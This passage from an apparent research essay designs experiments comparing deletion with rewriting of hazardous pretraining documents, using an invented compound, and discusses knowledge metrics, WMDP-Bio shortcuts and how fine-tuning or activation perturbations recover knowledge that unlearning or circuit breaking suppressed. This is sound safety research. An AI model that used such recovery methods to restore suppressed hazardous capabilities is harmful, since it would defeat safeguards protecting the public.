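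The paraphrase arm is needed because reframing changes both the wording and the attitude of a page. In the invented results, the paraphrase model scores 3 points below the keep model, so rewording alone has little effect. The reframe model scores another 7 points lower, probably because of the warnings. Without the paraphrase arm, the researchers might have attributed the whole 10-point drop to the warnings. The paraphrases should also have the same format as the reframed pages, such as classroom conversations, because Lee and colleagues found that format can change how much a model learns.

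The synthetic control is needed because text written by a language model may raise test scores whatever its topic, for instance by explaining things clearly or including many questions and answers. The strip model beats the delete model by 5 points, but the synthetic control gains 4 points from pages with no hazardous content. Technical details that leaked into the rewrites therefore probably explain very little of the 5-point gap.

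This control is imperfect because stripped pages still contain the word "quellite" and the control's pages don't. If a strip model clearly beat the control, it might have learned leaked facts or only become familiar with the vocabulary. Questions about particular details would help separate the two, because familiarity with the word doesn't help a model choose between, say, 61 and 84 degrees.

A seventh arm could test falsified documents, but it would need a rewriting model that works from a shared list of false facts.

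### Changing nothing but the flagged documents

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) give a method for changing a few training documents while keeping the rest of training the same. They took partly trained versions of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and repeated a short stretch of their training. In one experiment, they found documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and replaced them with unrelated ones. They kept all the other documents in their original order and used the same learning rate and optimizer state, which is a record of earlier steps that affects the size of each adjustment. Accuracy fell on the targeted facts and barely changed on the rest, as a well-controlled deletion arm should produce.

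A test of rewriting can work the same way, with each rewrite placed exactly where its original was. If a rewrite is shorter, harmless text can fill the remaining space. Otherwise, all the later text would shift forward, and the models would train on it in different batches.

Two models trained on identical data will still differ. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated some runs without changing anything and got different results, which they attribute to the way training is spread across chips. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation across three such runs was between 2.5 and 4.9 points on selected questions from three tests. A gap of a few points between single runs could therefore be noise.

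The rewrites should also appear at the same stage of training as the originals. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, reports which facts a model learned and forgot in each interval of 20,000 steps. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last interval, even though the learning rate was lowest then. If the originals are spread over all of pretraining but the rewrites appear only in annealing, as the falsified papers did in *Deep Ignorance*, the rewrites might seem to teach a lot just because they came late.

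Documents that the filter missed are harder to deal with, because they can teach every model the same facts. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced all the documents in one stretch of training that mentioned both halves of a fact, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than always choosing the most common answer would give. To suppress learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the data. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training, which they hadn't changed.

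To compare rewriting with deletion, researchers could search the unflagged text for the facts they plan to test and remove any matches from all six arms, including the keep arm. This is less realistic, since a developer's filter would have missed those documents, but it isolates what models learn from the rewrites. A second comparison that keeps the missed documents would show how much the choice of treatment matters in practice.

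Flagging fewer documents also makes the test cleaner. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that removing many documents changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects as well as the facts in the training data. This risk is greater for a blocklist that removes more than 8% of documents, like the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, than for a precise classifier that removes 1%.

### How extra versions multiply a fact

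Suppose the flagged documents contain 1 billion tokens and rewrites are 40% shorter than the originals. One rewrite per document comes to 0.6 billion tokens, which leaves the rewrite arm 0.4 billion short. The researchers can fill the gap with harmless text from the same field, taken from the delete arm's pool. Or they can generate enough rewrites to reach 1 billion tokens, an average of about 1.67 per document.

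Both options match the total number of tokens, but they differ in how often each fact appears in training. The table shows a hypothetical case in which ten flagged pages give the temperature for making quellite.

| Treatment | Original or rewritten text | Harmless filler | Mentions if every rewrite keeps the figure | Mentions if 70% keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1.0 billion | None | 10 | 10 |
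| Delete | None | 1.0 billion | 0 | 0 |
| One rewrite per document | 0.6 billion | 0.4 billion | 10 | 7 |
| 1.67 rewrites per document | 1.0 billion | None | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| Three rewrites per document | 1.8 billion | None | 30 | 21 |

With three rewrites per document, the temperature appears about twice as often in the training data as it does with the originals, even if 30% of the rewrites omit it. This arm's training data is also 0.8 billion tokens too long, so the researchers would have to cut that much ordinary text. If this model scored as high as the keep model, they couldn't tell whether the warnings had failed or the repetition had offset their effect.

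The main comparison should use one version per document, because the number of tokens and the number of mentions both match only in that case, apart from facts that the rewrites lose. In practice, developers might well make several versions. Maini and colleagues wrote 12 prompts for different styles, and their rewrites came to more than 100 billion tokens. Researchers can test the effect of extra versions separately by comparing three reframed versions of each page with three neutral paraphrases and with the original repeated three times.

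Because of the filler, the delete arm contains 0.6 billion more tokens of harmless chemistry than the reframe arm. That is less than 1% of all the training text, but it might be a large part of the chemistry. If this difference matters, the synthetic control is the better comparison because it has the same amounts of rewritten text and filler as the reframe arm. Asking the rewriting model to match the length of each original would avoid the need for filler, but the model might then pad the page with material that wasn't in the original.

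### Checking what the rewrites contain

The number of mentions depends on how many facts survive rewriting. To check this, an auditor first lists the facts in each original document. For quellite, these are the five details of the recipe.

The reframed page keeps all five facts. The stripped page loses four of them and turns "nine hours" into a remark that the process is slow, so the audit needs a category for facts that remain only in a vague form. The stripped page also says that people have made quellite in secret, which the original doesn't mention.

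For a large corpus, a language model can do most of this work. It reads only the rewrite and answers a question about each fact on the list. If it can answer 61 when asked for the temperature, the rewrite still contains that fact, even if the wording has changed. The model should also quote the sentence that supports each answer, because otherwise it might answer questions about real science from its training data. People can then check a sample of its answers.

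The auditor should count how often each fact remains across the whole corpus, as well as how many facts remain on each page. A model can still learn a full recipe from several pages if each is missing different details.

The auditor should also list the facts in each rewrite and mark any that have no match in the original. A rewriting model may add facts that the original lacks. If the original gives an incomplete recipe and the model has to explain why the recipe is dangerous, it might supply the missing step. The reframe arm would then contain hazardous information that the keep arm doesn't, and its higher score would come from that information rather than the framing.

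The last check is to run the filter again on the rewrites. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier suits this because its training data included 45,801 lecture, exam and article versions of hazardous papers, so it should flag a reframed page that has kept its facts. If it doesn't, the facts may be gone, or the classifier may have missed them in an unfamiliar format, such as a parent talking to a child. The list of surviving facts will show which happened. The blocklist is less useful here, since a stripped page could easily contain two blocked terms and no dangerous detail.

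O'Brien and colleagues kept all versions of a paper together when they split their data into training and test sets, so no version of a test paper appeared in the classifier's training data. The audit needs the same precaution, because a classifier trained on the original of a rewritten page may flag the rewrite for its resemblance to the original.

The researchers should keep rewrites that the filter flags again in the training data and report how many there are, because deleting them would turn the reframe arm into a mixture of reframing and deletion. In practice, a developer would probably delete them.

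### Planting invented facts

Nobody knows exactly how often a corpus of real documents states a fact, so researchers can instead invent facts and plant them in an ordinary corpus. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did this to study why models that learn a fact in one language often can't state it in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. A language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents for each fact in each language, including advertisements, news items and forum replies. The researchers aimed to show the models each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions that never appeared in training.

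Models that hadn't seen a fact scored at about chance, which confirms that the rest of the corpus didn't reveal the answers. In models with 360 million parameters, accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first 300 mentions of a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. A test of rewriting should keep the number of mentions in the range where accuracy rises steeply. If the originals mention a recipe 1,000 times, a treatment that removes half of the mentions will barely affect the score, and the rewrites will seem to have taught the model as much as the originals.

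Gaber and colleagues inserted the documents at random, so the actual counts varied. Facts with a target of 20 mentions averaged 20.6, with a standard deviation of 5. Researchers testing rewriting could record the actual counts or insert the documents on the same fixed schedule in every arm.

Researchers could invent 2,000 recipes like the one for quellite and apply a single treatment to all of them in each model. Or they could randomly assign the recipes to treatments within one model, training it on some in their original form, some reframed and some stripped. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) show in *Train Once, Answer All* that one training run can include many experiments. They trained a version of OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the text to run ten experiments at once, one of them on learning invented facts. The ordinary model was trained on the same data in the same order,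 apart from those changes. The two models scored almost the same on questions unrelated to the experiments, 55.2% and 55.5%.

The risk is that one treatment changes the effect of another. For instance, reframing some recipes as questions and answers could help a model retrieve the recipes it read in their original form. The questions in Allen-Zhu and Li's pretraining data helped their model retrieve biographies in this way.

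Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a test for this kind of interference. They take a partly trained model, train it briefly with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the text, and check whether the other experiments' results change. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no such effect among their own ten experiments, but most of those had little in common. They advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. Several treatments of invented recipes are very similar, so a single model seems suitable only for a pilot, and the main result should come from separate models.

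Bordt and Pawelczyk also built a program that tests the model on the invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusts how often they appear, so that the model has learned them by the end of training. This could help researchers find how many mentions the keep arm needs. But running it separately in each arm would cancel the effect they want to measure, because it would add mentions wherever a treatment slowed learning.

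Planted facts are safe to publish and easy to count, but they are simpler than real hazardous knowledge. The documents that Gaber and colleagues used average about 20 tokens and convey one attribute each, while a laboratory protocol may have dozens of steps that depend on one another. *FictionalQA* (2025), a public dataset of invented facts, is somewhat closer to real text because its documents imitate web styles instead of following a template. Li and colleagues' invented world of drugs is further from real text because its sentences came from templates and the models learned no ordinary science.

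Invented facts also have no connection to real science. A model can't work out from chemistry textbooks that quellite forms at 61 degrees, but it might narrow down the temperature for a real compound, so deletion will probably look more effective on planted facts than it is in practice. Rewriting may look safer too, because the rewriting model can't fill the gaps in a recipe for something that doesn't exist. Planted facts are best for measuring how much a model learns from each mention in each kind of rewrite. A flagged set of real documents about proxy knowledge would then show whether the result holds when the facts are connected to real science and the filter makes mistakes.

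### The retained share

A single number can place each rewriting arm between deletion and the originals. The retained share is

R = (K_rewrite − K_delete) ÷ (K_keep − K_delete)

where K is a model's score on the same test of knowledge. R is 0 if the rewrites teach no more than deletion leaves behind, and 1 if they teach as much as the originals.

On the cloze test in *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model scored 36.34% and the strong-filter model scored 24.44%. Suppose that a third model, trained on reframed versions of the flagged documents, scored 33%. Then

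R = (33 − 24.44) ÷ (36.34 − 24.44) = 8.56 ÷ 11.90 ≈ 0.72

and reframing would have preserved 72% of the gain in score that deletion removes. R can also be greater than 1, if the rewrites teach more than the originals, or slightly negative because of noise.

Gaber and colleagues use a similar ratio to measure transfer between languages. They estimate how much accuracy a model gains from each mention of a fact in a foreign language, then divide this by the gain from each mention in the language of the test. For a small model trained on English and Arabic, a mention in the other language raised accuracy only 0.9% as much as one in the test language. A stronger model learns more from every mention, so without the division, transfer would look better than it is. For the same reason, R is easier to compare across models and tests than a difference in points.

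With planted facts, researchers can also calculate how much a model learns from a reframed mention relative to an original one. This per-mention measure can differ greatly from R. If a developer makes three versions of every page, 10 original mentions become 30 reframed ones. If each of those teaches half as much as an original, together they teach about as much as 15 originals. R could then be above 1 even though the warnings halved what the model learned from each mention. A developer choosing between deletion and rewriting needs R, while the per-mention measure shows whether warnings interfere with learning.

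R also depends on which model sets the lower end of the scale. In the invented results at the start of this section, the strip model's R is (35 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30), or 0.17, when the delete model sets the lower end. If the synthetic control sets it instead, R falls to (35 − 34) ÷ (60 − 34), or 0.04. Researchers should report both values, since the first includes any benefit from training on model-written text and the second mostly excludes it.

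R becomes unreliable if deletion removes little knowledge. On the multiple-choice test in *Deep Ignorance*, where the keep and delete models are only 7.6 points apart, an error of 2.3 points in R's numerator would change R by 0.3. A model could also reach an R of 0.5 after training on far fewer than half the mentions of each fact, because accuracy rises fastest over the first few mentions.

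## How can knowledge be measured whatever the framing?

The retained share compares scores on a knowledge test, so a test that treats the arms unequally will distort it. Rewriting makes this a risk because a model trained on warnings about quellite might respond to a question about the temperature with a refusal or a safety lecture. A grader looking for "61" would mark both wrong, even if the model had learned the figure.

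### When a refusal looks like ignorance

Refusals can lower scores even on harmless questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 facts, many of them obscure, such as the year a small town was founded. A refusal counted the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. Li argues that if the newer model knows as much as the older one, refusals explain most of the gap.

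Differences are larger on dangerous topics. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals in biology, found that compliance with dangerous requests varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 leading models. Leading models all have substantial knowledge of biology, so most of this variation probably reflects how their developers trained them to respond.

The order of post-training steps can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training models both to admit ignorance and to decline unsafe requests. Models that learned the safety refusals first gave far fewer correct answers to factual questions, while those that learned them second kept their accuracy.

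Researchers could ignore refusals and score only the remaining answers. Slocum and colleagues did this for questions about recent events, which their ordinary model declined to answer half the time. In a comparison of rewriting with deletion, this could hide the knowledge being measured, because a model trained on reframed pages might refuse mostly when it recognises the topic, and those are the questions it is most likely to get right. Some safety methods leave no answer to score. Sam and colleagues needed a separate category for responses that ended as soon as the model produced a tag marking harmful text.

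### Scoring probabilities instead of replies

Base models avoid much of this problem because nobody has trained them to refuse. However, a base model trained on reframed pages may still follow a question with a warning, as its training text often did. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to possible answers is therefore more reliable than reading what it writes.

Suppose the reframe model is asked "At what temperature do people make quellite?" It gives a 90% probability to starting a warning, 4% to the correct answer, "61", and 1% each to "45", "72" and "84". Most of its replies would be warnings, but it gives "61" four times the probability of any of the wrong temperatures, so it has probably learned the correct one.

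Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn this idea into a definition of knowledge. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

In the example, the model gives 61 a higher probability than any of the three wrong temperatures, so K is 1. If the model gave 84 a probability of 5%, K would fall to 2/3. The 90% that goes to warnings doesn't affect K. The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question.

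The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its replies. In *Knowingly Wrong*, models fine-tuned on false answers also gave false answers to new questions, but in a multiple-choice test they still assigned higher probabilities to the true options.

Scores based on probabilities can also miss knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models about 1,700 facts, such as which label released a singer's records, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's internal activity. The classifier ranked answers better than any score based on probabilities, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A similar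 classifier, trained on other facts, would be a useful extra check if the reframe and delete models get similar scores.

Measuring propensity requires post-training, and every arm should get the same kind of post-training. Instruction training can shift knowledge scores even if it teaches little biology. In O'Brien and colleagues' results, the instruction-trained version of OLMo-2 7B scored 1.8 points lower than the base model on the robust multiple-choice questions and 2.4 points higher on the cloze test.

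### How Deep Ignorance repaired WMDP-Bio

Comparing probabilities doesn't help if the answer options reveal which one is correct. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that always choosing the longest option scores 42% on WMDP-Bio, close to the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues found, and that "All of the above" is usually right when it appears. Gemma 2B, a small model, answered 172 questions correctly whatever the order of the options, including 39 that it also got right in every order without seeing the question.

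Clues like these can also distort changes in a score. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), researchers removed a model's knowledge of computer security and then tried to restore it by retraining. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 WMDP questions on which accuracy rose, but for 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the suspicion that falsified biology papers raised scores in *Deep Ignorance* by helping the model use clues.

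To find the questions with such clues, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models only the answer options. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, whereas with random guessing they would all be correct on about 20 (1,273 ÷ 4³). Removing the 405 left the 868 robust questions.

The 868 remaining questions still contain some clues. The three models gave about 1,988 correct answers in total, and 1,215 of those (3 × 405) were to the removed questions. That leaves 773 correct answers out of 2,604 (3 × 868), or about 30%. A model might therefore score 5 points above chance on the robust test without reading the questions, which could explain up to half of the strong-filter model's lead over guessing.

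Not all of the removed questions were bad, though. The table gives the scores on each part of the test, from a slightly different evaluation than the one that produced the headline results.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

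The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the removed questions but by only 8.5 points on the rest. This suggests that the removed questions tested more than exam technique, because deleting biology papers should have little effect on exam technique.

The larger models may have answered many of these questions from knowledge. If the four options are "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the same sentence with Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, anyone who knows the capital can work out the question and answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, separates such cases from true shortcuts by having models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. It reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the original. Applying this method to the 405 questions might let researchers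 restore some of them and widen the narrow range between the keep and delete models. For now, it seems best to report scores for both the full and the robust test.

Public test questions can also leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can reproduce whole test questions with their reference answers, which suggests that this has happened. A web page that lists WMDP-Bio questions would contain many blocked terms, so a filter would probably flag it. The keep model would then train on the answers and the delete model wouldn't, which would exaggerate the effect of deleting real science. To prevent this, researchers should search the corpus for the test questions and remove them from every arm.

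### Scoring each answer separately

The cloze version of WMDP-Bio removes clues that depend on seeing the options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to find 197 questions that make sense only with the options visible, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer. That left 1,076. They gave the model each question four times, each time with a different answer, and calculated

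score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ log P(token | the question and the answer so far)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Suppose the question is when to add the ash to quellite, and each word is one token. The probabilities in this table are invented. The last column converts each score back into an average probability per token, which doesn't change the ranking.

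| Answer | Probability of each token | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the liquid turns green | 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.49 |
| When the liquid turns red | 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.37 |
| After three days | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.26 |
| At once | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.22 |

If researchers multiplied the probabilities, "At once" would score highest because it is short. Averaging them corrects for length, and the right answer scores highest. But a long answer full of predictable words can still get a high average without being true.

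The two versions of the test can also give different estimates of how much a model knows. Gemma-3 4B scored 52% on the robust multiple-choice questions, 9 points more than the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, but the two models had almost the same cloze score. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a larger gap between formats when they used a machine-optimised prefix to draw out knowledge that developers had tried to remove. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 53.9% when they scored the letter of the chosen option, but 26.3% when they checked the answer the model wrote. They recommend reporting results for several formats. An effect of rewriting that appears in only one format may have little to do with what the model knows.

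### Practice with the test format

A model trained on fewer exam-style documents might do badly on an exam for lack of practice. O'Brien and colleagues ruled this out for their weak-filter model by training both it and the unfiltered model on extra multiple-choice questions, which raised each model's score by about 2 points. Both models had already trained on 8.4 billion tokens of instruction exercises during annealing, which probably explains why more practice helped so little.

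The practice questions may have been a poor match for the test, which is one reason for caution. They came from the training portion of MMLU. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), this portion focuses on reading comprehension, while the test questions cover general knowledge.

Practice matters more in a comparison that includes rewriting, because the rewrites may contain questions and answers. The reframe model would then get practice that the keep model doesn't, and its higher score could be mistaken for knowledge. Giving every arm the same training on exam questions should reduce this difference, but the questions need to be about unrelated subjects and have different answer patterns. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, and its accuracy also rose on questions about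 invented authors it had never read about.

### Testing each fact in three framings

Even a well-repaired test can favour one arm if all its questions are in the same style. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simplified model of why. A language model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is reading, and its prediction mixes what it expects in each kind:

P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(next token | prompt, source) × P(source | prompt)

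The sum covers the possible sources, such as an encyclopaedia or a discussion forum. Suppose the reframe model gives "61" a probability of 60% in safety lessons and 10% in other text. If it gives a plain question a 10% chance of coming from a safety lesson, the probability of "61" is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%. A prompt that opens with a warning might raise the chance of a safety lesson to 90%, which would raise the probability of "61" to 55% without changing the model's knowledge.

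Some evidence suggests that real models behave like this. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes models trained on text with a tag marking each segment as good or bad. They seemed less capable when tested on text without tags, and the researchers suspected the unfamiliar format was the cause. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe a false law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

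Maini and colleagues deliberately encouraged this kind of separation. They inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, partly to help the model represent safe and unsafe text differently. Evaluators should test the knowledge of models trained this way both with and without the tag.

A crossed design would detect such effects by testing every fact in every framing, in every arm. For quellite, the model might have to continue each of these prompts:

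| Framing | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | At what temperature do people make quellite? The answer, in degrees, is |
| Technical | To prepare quellite, dissolve the salt and warm the solution, in degrees, to |
| Cautionary | Nobody should make quellite. Those who try warm the solution, in degrees, to |

The researchers score the probabilities a model gives to the same candidate answers under each framing. The prompts shouldn't copy sentences from any arm's training text, because that would test whether a model can recite a page. Using several wordings of each framing would also make the result depend less on any one phrase.

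The next table shows invented scores, with two possible results for the reframe model. In one, the model has learned most of the facts but associates them with warnings. In the other, it has learned fewer facts and can recall them in any framing.

| Model | Neutral | Technical | Cautionary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 60% | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| Delete | 30% | 31% | 29% | 30% |
| Reframe, facts tied to warnings | 36% | 33% | 57% | 42% |
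| Reframe, fewer facts learned | 42% | 44% | 40% | 42% |

The two models have the same average, and the neutral question is misleading. It puts the retained share at 0.2 for the model whose facts are tied to warnings and at 0.4 for the model that learned fewer facts. But anyone trying to extract a recipe can try several framings. If each model is scored on its best framing, the retained share is (57 − 31) ÷ (66 − 31), or 0.74, for the model whose facts are tied to warnings and 0.37 for the model that learned fewer facts.

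Researchers should therefore report the results for each framing, along with those for the best one. Choosing the best framing after seeing all the results would favor framings that scored well by luck, so researchers could choose it using half of the facts and calculate the retained share from the other half.

### Why loss on whole documents can mislead

Loss can measure knowledge without questions, even in models too weak to pass an exam. Rathi and Radford used it to measure medical knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues used it for biology. But loss on a whole document depends on both how well the model knows the facts and how familiar it is with the style.

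Suppose researchers measure loss on a new technical page about quellite that has 100 tokens, eight of which carry the facts. The delete model has read plenty of harmless chemistry papers, so it predicts the style well. The reframe model has read classroom lessons in place of some technical pages, so it finds the style slightly harder to predict. These figures are invented:

| Model | Loss on each of 92 ordinary tokens | Loss on each of 8 fact tokens | Average loss |
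|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.92 |
| Delete | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.16 |
| Reframe | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.20 |

The reframe model contains as much knowledge of the facts as the keep model, but its average loss is higher than the delete model's. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that reframing removes more knowledge than deletion.

Scoring only the tokens that state facts avoids most of this. These tokens can be marked using the auditor's list of facts, which the experiment already needs for checking the rewrites. A name such as "lamp spirit" should count as one fact, because the second word is easy to predict from the first. If a page repeats a temperature, only the first mention should count, because the model can copy later ones.

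Style can still affect the fact tokens, for instance if the reframe model expects a lesson to say "very hot" where a protocol would give a number. Comparing the true value with a false one in the same place helps to correct for this:

margin = log P(61 | the text so far) − log P(84 | the text so far)

If the style makes every number less likely by the same factor, the margin stays the same. Averaging over several false values would keep one unusually likely number from determining the result. The passages should also use all three framings, because the margin can't correct for a fact the model produces only after a warning.

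### Adding solved examples to the prompt

Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the real question, is an easy way to check whether a test without examples has missed knowledge. The examples show the model that it should answer and what form the answer should take. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes a test with five solved multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers also left the name of the subject out of the prompt because including it made models more likely to refuse.

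O'Brien and colleagues used 16 solved examples that were not part of the test. Their filtered models still showed less proxy knowledge than the unfiltered one, which is further evidence that format alone did not cause the gap.

A test of rewriting should compare how much the examples help each arm. If they raise the keep model's score by 2 points and the reframe model's by 10, the plain test probably understated what the reframe model knew. Every arm needs the same examples, which should not reveal facts about the compounds in the test. The correct options in the examples also shouldn't usually be the longest, or the model may learn to pick the longest option.

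### What factual questions leave out

A model could know every fact in the quellite recipe and still be unable to help someone make it, because planning an experiment and working out why it failed are different skills from recalling a temperature. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP-Bio doesn't directly measure dangerous capability, which may also require interpreting images or using tools over many steps.

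A test based on the original recipe could bias a comparison of rewriting with deletion, because a rewrite may add useful facts that the test doesn't cover. For example, an added warning may explain which mistakes ruin a batch of quellite and how to recognise them, which is useful to someone making it. The audit for added facts should catch some of this material, and the test could then include questions about it.

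Practical tasks would cover more. Slocum and colleagues taught a model the wrong baking temperature for cakes, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and checked which temperature it used. They also asked for rough estimates that depended on the false fact, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. An equivalent test for quellite might have the model program a laboratory heater or find the mistake in a procedure that adds the ash too early.

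These tasks need more capable models than those trained in most filtering experiments. If the keep model can't write working code or follow a long procedure, it will fail just as the delete model does, whatever it has learned about quellite.

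## Can fine-tuning show whether knowledge is absent or only hidden?

A knowledge test can miss facts that a model has stored. If the reframe model fails a question about quellite, it may never have learned the temperature, or it may have tied the figure so closely to warnings that none of the prompts brought it out. Further training can help researchers find out which. A model that has stored the fact should start producing it after very little training, while one that lacks it should take longer because it has to learn it from the new text.

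This logic comes from research on safety methods that developers apply to finished models. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly alters its surface behaviour, which more fine-tuning can reverse. Deletion should be harder to undo because the model never trains on the documents.

### Ten thousand steps on proxy papers

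To test how long the effects of deletion would last, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on the WMDP papers. Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and covered about 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. They did four runs on each model: two adjusted all the weights, and two used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

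The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model after all this fine-tuning. The circuit-breaking models, which had trained on the flagged documents, recovered much sooner. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training.

The question writers used some of the WMDP papers, so a rising score could reflect new learning as well as recall. The circuit-breaking models recovered faster than the filtered models on the same text, which suggests that the circuit-breaking models had hidden knowledge.

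A second test avoids most of this problem. The researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* likewise found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored knowledge that two other methods were supposed to have removed. If unrelated text brings the answers back, the model must already have had most of them.

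But a higher score doesn't always mean knowledge has returned. O'Brien and colleagues also searched for disturbances to a model's internal activity that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly. The disturbances worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice test but not in the cloze test. The researchers suspect they triggered general tricks for choosing between options.

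They also doubt that 10,000 steps is a lot. The ten earlier studies they compare used at most 3,000, but anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what each model was trained on, and less than 1% of the text that the strong filter removed. Better settings might also have recovered more knowledge.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one such run costs about $50 in chip time and says this is enough to reverse the filter. A full reversal would probably cost more, since the filtered models hadn't caught up by the end. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would need scarcer expertise.

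### Relearning the style before the facts

Three other experiments fine-tuned models until their loss on text about the removed subject matched that of an unfiltered model. Each compared filtering with RMU, a method that pushes a trained model's internal activity on an unwanted subject towards a random pattern. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens were needed to match the unfiltered model's loss after each method, relative to document filtering in the same experiment.

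| Experiment | Largest model | RMU | Document filtering | Most resistant method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 1 | 8.7 (token removal) |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 0.15 | 1 | 1.1 (erasing reserved parameters) |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | 1.5 (on a filtered model) | 1 | 20.4 (suppression during pretraining) |

Shilov and colleagues' narrower filter withstood fine-tuning on 85 million tokens of biology, while RMU withstood 13 million. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU. In the same experiment, the RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. A model that seems to have the least knowledge before fine-tuning can therefore be among the quickest to recover it.

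*DETER*, from November 2026, describes a way to make a filtered model harder to retrain. The researchers removed medical documents from the training data, but after every 50 ordinary steps they used some of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make medical text harder to predict. At about 1 billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The ratio between these token counts was about 3 at the smallest size, 113 million parameters, and grew with each increase in size.

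The filter had already removed about 99% of medical documents, so there was probably little knowledge left to suppress. The extra steps seem to have made medicine harder to learn, so the suppressed model did not necessarily have twenty times less medical knowledge. Slow relearning can show that retraining a model takes a lot of compute without showing how much the model knew at the start.

Fast relearning can also be misleading. At 521 million parameters, the model with filtering alone matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after 0.12 million tokens, or about three steps, which is too little text to teach a model medicine. But its loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, was 1.54 higher when the two models matched on medical papers. The filtered model had apparently learned how medical papers are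 written but no more of the answers.

Someone who looked only at loss on the papers might have concluded that the filter had hidden medical knowledge instead of keeping it out. The same problem may help explain why filtering looks only slightly more durable than RMU in Rathi and Radford's experiment but far more durable than circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*, which scored answers to questions. However, the experiments also differ in subject, model size and safeguard. Either way, the result from *DETER* is another reason not to rely on whole-document loss.

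### Counting computation instead of tokens

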